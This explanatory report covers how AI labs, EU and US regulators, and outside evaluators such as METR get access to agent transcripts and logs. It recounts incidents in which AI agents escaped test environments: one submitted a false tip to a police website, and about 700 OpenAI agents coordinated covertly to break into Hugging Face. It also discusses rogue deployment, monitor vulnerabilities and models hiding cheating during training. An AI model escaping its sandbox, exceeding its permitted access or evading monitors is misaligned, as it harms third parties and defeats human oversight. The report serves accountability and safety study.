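Reading 481 million transcripts at three minutes each would take 24 million hours, so a company has to search that many by machine. The results depend on what it searches for. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When it finds either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The false tip would probably not have triggered it, since the model was supposed to have internet access and only filled in a public form.

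The text of a transcript can also mislead people who search it. In the three cases found in July, the prompt described Claude's environment as a simulation without internet access. Anthropic says that a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner had left the connection open. Anyone looking for runs with internet access would have missed these if they had relied on the prompt.

Anthropic told the police that it had shut down the test and added a validation step for future ones. It also restricted its models' internet access, though reports differ on how much. ITmedia reports that Anthropic halted this access for all internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its safeguards and monitoring work, while Ghaffary, in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, mentions limits on some types of access during testing.

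### Who may read users' conversations

Vendors restrict which employees may open customers' transcripts, although Anthropic could read its own test transcripts freely. OpenAI's 2025 terms for API customers let authorised staff open customer content to provide engineering support, investigate abuse and comply with the law. Outside contractors bound by confidentiality could also review content for abuse. Anthropic's staff needed a reason, such as the user's consent or a suspected breach of policy. Google had human reviewers read some consumer Gemini chats and could keep those chats for up to three years, even if the user deleted their history.

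A reviewer may disclose a conversation without any outside request. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, a commentary on a personal website, states that Anthropic voluntarily reported two users' conversations to police within six weeks. One user had allegedly threatened the company's chief executive. Brinsa complains that Anthropic has published no threshold for such reports, so users cannot tell what would lead to one.

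The vendor's rules do not apply to the deployer's staff. In the lamp case, whoever administers the shop's monitoring system may be able to read every customer's email to the refund agent. A customer would have to check the shop's privacy policy to find out whether they can.

### Whether to keep more

The main reason to keep records longer is that people discover problems late. If the false tip had come from a customer's agent, and the only transcript had been in a vendor's 30-day log, the vendor would have deleted it on 17 August, six weeks before Anthropic found the real one. The vendor would have deleted the record of the January break-in even longer before the break-in was discovered. Anthropic's second search succeeded only because the transcripts the first had missed still existed. Longer retention also helps with rare failures, which OpenAI says may take prolonged observation to detect.

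But an intruder can steal a stored conversation, an employee can misuse it, or a court can demand it. Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests affects users' privacy much more directly than monitoring a training run. Keeping more records would not have shortened the 72 days, because Anthropic had the transcript throughout.

A custodian could keep different parts of the record for different periods. It might delete the text of conversations after 30 days but keep a list of the agent's actions for a year, with the time, tool, account and address contacted for each. Such a list would have shown that a model sent a form to a police website. That is reason enough to ask questions, and the police had the wording of the form. The list would expose much less about users than full transcripts, although the addresses an agent visits can also be revealing.

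The list would help little with the expenses agent that reimbursed a sightseeing tour, because that mistake was visible only in the text. To catch such an error, someone has to read the text or run a suitable scanner on it before the custodian deletes it.

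## What does the law let regulators see?

Companies largely decide how long to keep logs and who may read them. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, limits that choice for systems it classes as high-risk. These include tools that rank job applicants, score credit or mark exams, and AI that performs a safety function in products such as medical devices. The lamp shop's refund agent would almost certainly not be high-risk, so the Act's logging rules would not require the shop to record the €40 refund.

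### Duties to record, explain, keep and hand over logs

If a supplier sells employers a tool for ranking job applicants, the supplier is the provider under the Act and each employer is a deployer.

Article 12 requires providers to build high-risk systems that "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime, according to *Article 12*, a copy of the official text from the non-profit Future of Life Institute. The recorded events must help people notice risks and major changes to the system, and help the provider and deployer monitor it in use. The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who checked the result.

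Providers of other high-risk systems must work out for themselves which events are relevant. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging the usual items (inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors) does not satisfy Article 12 when people and AI share the work, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. For example, a log might show that a recruiter approved the tool's ranking of applicants but not whether the recruiter had opened any applications.

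Where relevant, Article 13 requires the supplier's instructions for use to describe how employers can collect, store and interpret the logs.

*Article 19 Automatically generated logs* (2024), SpringLex's copy of the official text, requires providers to keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. Article 26 puts the same duty on deployers. Six months is much longer than the 30 days for which some model vendors keep requests, but it can still be too short. Anthropic found its models' January break-in only in August, by which time logs kept for only six months would have expired.

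These duties don't give outsiders any access, but Article 21 requires a provider to give a competent authority access to the logs "upon a reasoned request" (text published by the Future of Life Institute). The authority must justify the request and keep what it receives confidential.

### Only logs under the company's control

Articles 19, 21 and 26 cover logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control". If an employer runs the ranking tool on its own servers, the provider may have no logs to hand over. The employer must keep the logs, but Article 21 applies only to providers. To get them, an authority would have to use its general powers to demand data, which also apply to deployers such as the employer.

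If the supplier rents a language model from a vendor, the vendor also holds part of the record. The vendor is not the provider of the ranking tool, so the six-month rule does not stop it from deleting its copy after 30 days. But the Act requires the supplier and vendor to agree in writing on the information and technical access the supplier needs to comply. That agreement could cover the vendor's logs, although the Act does not list logs among the agreement's terms.

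The limit is reasonable in one respect, since a company cannot produce a file it never had. But it also lets a supplier reduce what it must hand over by leaving all the logs with its customers. An authority investigating the tool as a whole might then have to approach hundreds of employers.

### Start dates and standards

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Its preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states that were slow to set up their authorities.

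Even then, the logging rules will not apply to many older systems. They will cover a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A supplier that launches a ranking tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same design without meeting the rules. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design does not change.

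Standards are meant to turn Article 12's general wording into specifications engineers can implement. The European draft, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Once the EU cites a finished standard in its Official Journal, authorities will presume that systems that follow it meet the legal requirements it covers. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, was in draft in 2025, and following it does not by itself bring that presumption. The new start dates will apply whether or not the standards are ready.

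### Inspections and other powers

Each EU country appoints market surveillance authorities, which check that products comply with EU law. Under general product rules, they can demand documents and data, enter business premises and inspect without warning. The AI Act also gives them full access to a high-risk system's documentation and training data. They can demand source code only if they need it to assess the system and other methods have proved insufficient.

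The European Commission's AI Office takes over this role when the same company, or group of companies, develops both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, such as the developer's own chat assistant. The AI Office also supervises AI in very large online platforms and search engines. There are exceptions for areas such as critical infrastructure, and national authorities still supervise deployers outside the developer's group.

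The European Union text gives the AI Office unusually specific powers over records. During an inspection, its officials can examine data on any medium, copy it, question staff and seal records. The AI Office can also order a company to retain any data the Office considers necessary for checking compliance. These powers already apply to the parts of the Act in force, such as the ban on certain uses of AI. However, officials can enter only premises in the EU, and a company may keep its logs elsewhere. The AI Office can inspect remotely, but this might be harder if the company resists.

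A retention order could matter a great deal because the AI Office can impose fines for up to five years after a breach, while a company might keep its logs for only six months. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to take up the case, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will. If it takes all four, at most two months remain before the oldest relevant entries disappear.

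Under the amended Article 77, bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, ask the market surveillance authority for documents created or maintained under the Act. That authority obtains them from the provider or deployer if necessary. An equality body investigating the ranking tool could get evidence this way without finding out which company held it. It could also still use any power it has under other laws to ask a company directly.

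### General-purpose models

The Commission has separate powers over general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information from their developers, evaluate the models and fine the developers. Before then, it could approach developers only informally, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, notes that the Commission's AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and may use its formal powers if the dialogues do not resolve its concerns.

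The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) reproduces the detailed rules for evaluations, in force since 10 August. The Commission can ask for access to the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it, and for the ability to inspect and change the system's state during use. It can also ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The list does not include stored logs. Officials with the same access as the developer's engineers might well be able to open them, but the purpose of this power is to evaluate the model, and nobody has yet tested how far it extends to records of past use.

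The Commission can also require a developer to switch off logging of the Commission's own access when necessary to protect the evaluation. This addresses a weakness of hybrid access, which is that the custodian learns what the requester is looking for. But the developer may then have no independent record of what the evaluators did to its systems.

The type of access differs from one power to another:

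| Power | Who can use it | What they receive | Type of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for logs under Article 21 | National authorities, or the AI Office for systems it supervises | Logs that the provider controls | Hybrid if the provider retrieves specified entries, direct if officials search the full log |
| Inspection | The same authorities | Records that officials choose, including copies | Direct |
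| Request for information | The same authorities, and the Commission for general-purpose models | Answers and documents | Indirect |
| Model evaluation | The Commission or independent experts | The model, possibly with its hosting infrastructure | Direct for the model, untested for logs |
| Request under Article 77 | Fundamental rights bodies | Documents obtained by another authority | Hybrid |
| Serious incident report | The authority responsible | The company's account | Indirect |

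Articles 12, 13, 19 and 26 are missing from the table because they only determine whether there will be anything to read.

### The Commission's questions about escaped agents

The Commission first used its powers over general-purpose models to send companies written questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that about ten companies with the most advanced models were asked about safety and about 20 were asked about copyright, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The Commission did not name the recipients when it announced the letters, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

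The AI Office's October inquiry concerned the summer's incidents, in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The requests included questions about security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, a Bloomberg article citing people familiar with the matter, reports that the Commission also wanted details of the breaches and asked whether they had affected organisations in the EU.

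ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission asked further questions on 6 November about how many incidents had occurred, which had happened in Europe and which models were involved. Virkkunen said the companies had filed incident reports but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press. Virkkunen added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing.

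The main weakness of this approach is that the access is indirect. In the reported questions, the Commission asks the companies for counts and explanations, and a company can answer honestly and still be wrong. At the end of July, for example, Anthropic could have told the Commission only about the three break-ins it had found so far. To learn that there might be a fourth, the Commission would have needed to ask which transcripts Anthropic had searched and how, or to search them itself.

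It is also unclear whether the companies were required to answer. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* notes that the Commission can make a simple request or a formal decision, and that nobody had disclosed which it used. Under the Omnibus rules for AI systems, a request by decision is binding. A company may decline a simple request, but it risks a fine if it replies with misleading information.

Lawyers also dispute whether the Act applies. It exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the inquiry as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. A Commission official argued that the exemption ends once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Bloomberg's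 sources suggested a second argument, that the incidents could show a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the courts reject both arguments, the Commission may have no right to the records of the tests in which the incidents happened.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the European Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies. Formal proceedings could open in December or January, and fines could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

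The Commission is building secure test environments so that it does not have to rely on developers' statements about their models, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports. These should help it find out what a model can do, but they will not show what the model did in July.

### Incident reports in the United States

California and New York require developers to report serious incidents but do not give regulators access to the logs behind the reports. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The report includes the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description in plain language and whether the incident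 involved the company's internal use of the model.

The definition is narrow. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer counts only under further conditions, including a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face intrusion caused no reported injuries, so it may not have qualified. Large developers must also regularly send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the companies again choose the evidence.

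New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, requires a similar report within 72 hours of the developer determining that an incident has occurred. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, with an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The shorter deadline means officials learn of incidents sooner, but the developer may have read less of its own record when it reports.

The federal FRONTIER Act is still a proposal. Individual members of Congress cannot compel a company to hand over logs, though a court or a congressional committee with subpoena power can. OpenAI could therefore decline to provide logs when two members of the House asked about the Hugging Face intrusion.

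### An example from finance

Financial regulators have long had stronger rights to automated records. Under MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities markets, firms that use high-frequency trading algorithms must keep accurate, time-sequenced records of every order, including cancelled ones, and give them to the authority on request. Because the law specifies which events a firm must record, a supervisor can compare the firm's records with those of the exchange. Article 12 of the AI Act does not list specific events for most systems, and often no one else has a record of an agent's internal steps.

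IOSCO, the international association of securities regulators, has a 2026 toolkit to help its members supervise the use of AI. IOSCO can recommend what supervisors should ask about, but it cannot give them legal powers, so they can still demand only the records that national law entitles them to.

### Too many logs for too few officials

A common objection to wider powers is that authorities lack the staff to use them. The news agency Agence Europe reported in 2026 that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. If all 40 spent 1,600 hours a year reading transcripts, at three minutes each, they would need a little over a month to read the 141,000 in Anthropic's first review and about 375 years to read the 481 million in its later search. The Omnibus calls for "adequate resources" for the AI Office but sets no figure.

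Supporters of the present approach can reply that nobody needs to read everything, because regulators can request only the records of one known incident, and that amount is manageable. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions from the July intrusion, according to Hardwareluxx. One official spending a minute on each would finish in about 290 hours.

The reply is convincing for incidents that someone has already noticed. It is much weaker for the cases Virkkunen described, where the company does not know what its agents have done, because an authority cannot name the relevant session in a request. The authority could instead ask for a random sample of 10,000 sessions, which one person could read in just under four months, or have a scanner search the full log for rarer problems.

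Both methods require technical skill more than large numbers of readers. The AI Office can appoint outside experts and auditors to help with the systems it supervises, and it can recover its costs from a company that turns out to have broken the rules.

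## What have outside auditors been allowed to see?

Outside auditors have no legal right to a developer's records, so they see only what the developer agrees to show them. At the start of 2026, developers mostly gave them selected documents and answers to questions. By November, Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. METR, the non-profit that produced the *Frontier Risk Report*, took part in most of these arrangements.

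### Reviews of a company's own account

In October 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk that its models might sabotage its work. METR received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. Its access was indirect because Anthropic supplied the evidence.

Anthropic shared more for the next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) received the unredacted text and other materials, and its March review covered the redactions as well as the argument. Because METR has read both versions, it can tell readers of the public one whether the missing passages matter.

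METR could publish a negative verdict even with indirect access. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February analysis of the risks from AI that automates AI research, and found that the analysis did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Earlier METR research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. But METR was only reviewing Anthropic's evidence, and its criticism of the survey did not supply a better measurement.

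A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to a March entry in METR's *Updates*. This kind of access helps an evaluator judge how much to trust the monitor's records, even without reading many of them.

### The Frontier Risk Report

The *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March. Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought. Each also gave METR non-public information about what the models could do, how fast they were improving, and how the company used and monitored AI internally.

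METR examined whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not make it highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring.

METR had direct access to the models, so it could run its own tests and read their reasoning in full. It had mostly indirect access to records of the agents' everyday work, relying on what the companies told it. METR could therefore establish what agents could do more reliably than what they had already done.

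METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided what non-public information METR could disclose. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they received a draft a week before publication, and METR made small changes in response to their comments. Under some earlier agreements, METR had needed a company's approval to publish an evaluation.

The agreements also let any company withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its information, so readers cannot tell from the report whether a fifth company started the process and withdrew. Companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR disclosed that they had done so only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

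METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected its decisions. It contested redactions only when it had fairly strong reasons, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

### METR's proposal of 14 October

METR's next agreement with OpenAI gave it deeper access but less freedom to publish. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, each sent a researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring in July and August. They wrote a 61-page private report but could publish only a broad summary and could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* (2026).

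On 14 October, METR published a proposal for giving the public a clearer picture of the risk that developers lose control of advanced AI. METR asked for a broad range of internal transcripts, including those from training. It also wanted to sample from checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training.

Training transcripts can contain evidence of behaviour that the finished model no longer shows. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. Developers call the record of one attempt a rollout. If a model cheats openly early in training and later learns to hide it, tests of the finished model might find nothing, but the early rollouts would still contain the cheating. An assessor who can run the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, could give each one the same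 task to find roughly when the behaviour changed.

METR also asked for enough computing capacity to process about 400 million input tokens a minute. If the average transcript contained 20,000 tokens, AI models could process 20,000 transcripts a minute at that rate, and the 481 million transcripts in Anthropic's later search in about 17 days.

METR also proposed private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that for experiments on unreleased models, METR's ideal was the direct access to code and infrastructure that an employee studying the same question would have.

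### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced that six METR employees, working inside the company as embedded outside evaluators, had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

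METR is the only evaluator in the highest of the three tiers that Anthropic is developing:

| Tier | What the evaluator can examine | Who controls publication | Type of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Material for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve | Mostly indirect |
| 2 | More information than in tier 1 | The evaluator, subject to redactions it can publicly challenge | Depends on who selects the records |
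| 3 | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment staff can see | Similar to tier 2 | Direct for internal records |

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic may expand SecureBio's access and publication rights afterwards. NDTV reports that Anthropic is also working with Faculty, which Accenture owns, and is in talks with others, including Hugging Face.

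Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly that a redaction goes too far, without revealing the content. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open.

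Auditors still cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic worries that evaluators who also work for other companies could leak details of the architecture. According to Clubic, Anthropic will generally try to share them, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. METR's team works separately from the rest of METR, so colleagues on other Anthropic projects cannot see its work.

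Because customer data is excluded, the six assessors can study what Claude does inside Anthropic but cannot open the sessions of a customer such as the lamp shop. If an agent misbehaved only when customers used it, the assessors would have to learn of it from someone else. Anthropic's hybrid pilot covers some of this gap, but only with categories and percentages.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* drew on deeper access than METR had in May, when it could only criticise Anthropic's evidence on automated research. With that access, METR made its own estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a confidence interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration, with some uncertainty, to AI doing AI research.

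Information about unreleased models was important to this result. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in his newsletter article *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with only the public models, a reader could still argue that the pace had not changed apart from a single jump. Ajeya Cotra of METR described the work as a "deep-access investigation" lasting several months, so it probably began before Anthropic announced the three tiers.

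### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. It promised them some of the internal resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the needs of each evaluation, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The four agreements differ considerably:

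| Assessor | Subject | Material | Type of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, records of training interventions, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | Direct for some models, largely indirect for records |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, rollouts and monitoring records from that run | Direct within the one run |
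| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, the tests, their results and safety documents | Direct for selected models, indirect for records |
| Goodfire | Problems during training, studied through the model's internal workings | Internal models and systems | Mainly access to the model |

Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce has six weeks, and it and OpenAI intend to do about eight more weeks of work in early 2027. These terms come from OpenAI's and Apollo's announcements, as quoted in Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi.

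METR's agreement is the closest to a free search of the logs. Within one chosen training run, METR can set its own priorities and refine its searches as it learns more. The findings will cover only that run, but the agreement is an advance on the *Frontier Risk Report*, for which companies mostly described their records to METR.

Apollo's task will be harder if OpenAI selects the records. One claim Apollo will assess is that models have not attempted to subvert OpenAI's controls during internal use. For the first stage, OpenAI promised to share cases of behaviour that its monitors had flagged. These cases would not include any attempt the monitors missed, so Apollo would also need a sample of unflagged transcripts.

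Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two public reports, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce has less freedom and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks the Goodfire arrangement looks much like contract work.

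### What employees say in conversation

Apollo cannot publish information based on discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Suppose an engineer mentions informally that a monitor was switched off for a week in August. Apollo could ask OpenAI for an attestation or check the monitoring records for a week with no entries. If Apollo finds the gap, it can report the gap without relying on the engineer. If it has no access to those records and OpenAI refuses to attest, readers will learn only that a refusal limited the assessment.

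Such remarks are arguably worth checking, since the engineer may have misremembered the week or may not know that a second monitor was running. But unless the assessor has enough access to confirm a true remark, the rule lets the company decide whether it becomes usable evidence. By requesting an attestation, the assessor also reveals to the company what they have heard, and perhaps from whom.

OpenAI also approves in advance which employees Apollo can speak to. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI responds that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. That helps an assessor who knows whom to ask for, but under this rule an employee still cannot raise a concern quietly.

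METR's proposal for private interviews would avoid much of this problem. Anthropic's instruction to treat METR's staff as colleagues also avoids much of it, although employees might still worry about how their managers would react.

### How much assurance the schemes provide

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposed four "AI assurance levels" for comparing how much confidence different audits' conclusions deserve. AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems. Higher levels require more access and less reliance on the company's own statements. AAL-4, the highest, is continuous verification designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

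The *Frontier Risk Report* covered whole companies, a broader scope than AAL-1 requires, but it relied too heavily on the companies' own statements to rank much higher. OpenAI's agreements also seem closest to AAL-1, since most are short and all are narrow in subject. METR's work at Anthropic probably reaches AAL-2, because the team can check what managers say against internal documents and transcripts.

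None of the schemes comes close to AAL-4. The assessors work on the company's equipment and read records produced by the company's systems, so a company determined to deceive them could change the records before they see them.

The type of access is a poor measure of an audit as a whole. METR has direct access to the rollouts from OpenAI's largest run, which should give it good evidence about that run. But it would learn nothing from them about a smaller run that went badly wrong. An auditor with indirect access to summaries of every run might at least find out that the smaller run existed.

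### Six people and a company's output

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". With employee-level access, the team has as much to read as an employee, including risk reviews, training documents, incident reports and test results. Krell expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up.

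Anthropic compares its scheme to banking, where regulators station examiners inside large banks because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider. Krell thinks the comparison works against the company, since large banks have teams of resident examiners who rotate and follow procedures developed over decades. Anthropic admits the parallel is imperfect.

Auditors can read a random sample of transcripts. At three minutes each, six people could read 10,000 in about two working weeks. To find rarer faults, they would need scanners, and the computing capacity in METR's proposal would help most with this if the scanners are reliable. A very small team can also find serious problems, as a single METR employee did at Anthropic in three weeks.

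A narrower version of Krell's objection still holds. In Krell's experience of security audits, two auditors find real faults in the areas they have time to reach, and clients then take the report as assurance about the areas they didn't. Six people can establish that a problem exists, but not that a whole company is free of problems.

Anthropic could not fix this quickly by offering outside auditors more desks. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said the organization was struggling to hire enough researchers, even though it had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*.

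### Access that a company can withdraw

METR has access to Anthropic, and four assessors have access to OpenAI, because the companies chose and invited them. Bank examiners, by contrast, enter a bank on a regulator's authority. An evaluator that wants to be invited back next year has a reason to avoid disputes with the company, and METR confirms in its account of the *Frontier Risk Report* that such concerns influenced what it published.

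Public commitments make it harder for a company to withdraw from outside audits than it was in the spring. A company could leave the *Frontier Risk Report* without anyone outside noticing, but Anthropic has now named METR, described the team's access and given up its veto. If the six assessors had to leave, Anthropic would probably have to explain why. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have also signed a White House agreement on independent evaluation.

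However, the agreement does not seem to guarantee any particular level of access. OpenAI says its November programme supports its commitments under the agreement, although its assessors see much less than METR does at Anthropic. A company could therefore reduce its evaluators' access considerably and still say it allows independent assessments. Only a legal right, such as the European authorities' power to inspect certain AI systems, would remove the need for the company's consent.

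### Redactions that removed key findings

METR's assessment of research at Anthropic was an early test of the new publication terms. METR told readers that the redactions had removed some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. thezvi reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further acceleration. The public version still included METR's conclusion that it had observed no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

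Readers therefore get an important conclusion without much of the evidence for it. A sceptic who expects a shortage of computing power to slow progress cannot check how METR addressed that possibility. Anthropic may have had a legitimate reason to withhold the evidence, because an analysis of what limits its research would probably also be useful to a competitor. A person familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that a recurring difficulty is that the information a company most wants to protect can be what an evaluator needs to assess the risk.

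Anthropic's terms can be defended on the grounds that METR published its conclusion and disclosed that evidence was missing. METR's summer agreement with OpenAI would not have allowed it to disclose the redactions, and in the *Frontier Risk Report* it disclosed redactions only if it judged them highly relevant. Anthropic's terms are better than both because readers who know that important evidence is missing can at least lower their confidence in the conclusion.

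That protection depends on how much the evaluator can say about what is missing. A statement that the missing passage concerns computing power, and that the conclusion would be weaker without it, is much more useful than "Some key findings are missing." A second evaluator with access to the full text could also check whether the evidence supports the conclusion and publish only the verdict, much as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's redacted sabotage report.

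### Sam Altman's September pledge

On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to slow progress and proposed embedded evaluators as a first step. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems.

The November agreements do not provide that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk meaningfully to employees. Staff may discuss a problem on Slack long before anyone writes a formal report. An ordinary employee can also talk to colleagues without first checking whether the company has approved them.

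OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assignment is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR proposed in October. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, whereas METR can publish findings on Anthropic's practices.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed make a similar complaint, all saying that the new structure makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants to hide. According to thezvi, they were dismissed ostensibly for sharing information improperly in an outside safety collaboration. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls watching outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access during Balesni's last week at the company, and asking colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate after Altman's promise. The dismissals could also make remaining staff more cautious with assessors, even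 in conversations that are allowed.

OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, says assessors are getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Both statements may well be true, and METR's access to training rollouts supports Ahmad's. They are reasons to start with a limited pilot, but the pilot still isn't what Altman promised.

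OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but they had not settled its scope when OpenAI announced the programme. Their next agreement will be an early indication of whether auditors are getting deeper access.

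## What did the logs of the Hugging Face incident show investigators?

In the summer of 2026, before it signed the November agreement, METR examined OpenAI's records to investigate the Hugging Face intrusion. The investigation is the best-documented case of hybrid access so far. OpenAI kept the records and ran the searches, while the investigators received unredacted transcripts, asked for more and published their own account. OpenAI and Hugging Face also published reports, so readers can compare what each party learned from its records.

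### The incident

In July, OpenAI was using the ExploitGym benchmark to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. It intended the agents to work alone and without internet access. About 1,200 of them instead found a way to exchange messages through a shared internal service, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, according to METR. Some of the agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the intrusion on 16 July without identifying the model responsible. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its agents were involved, and said so publicly the next day.

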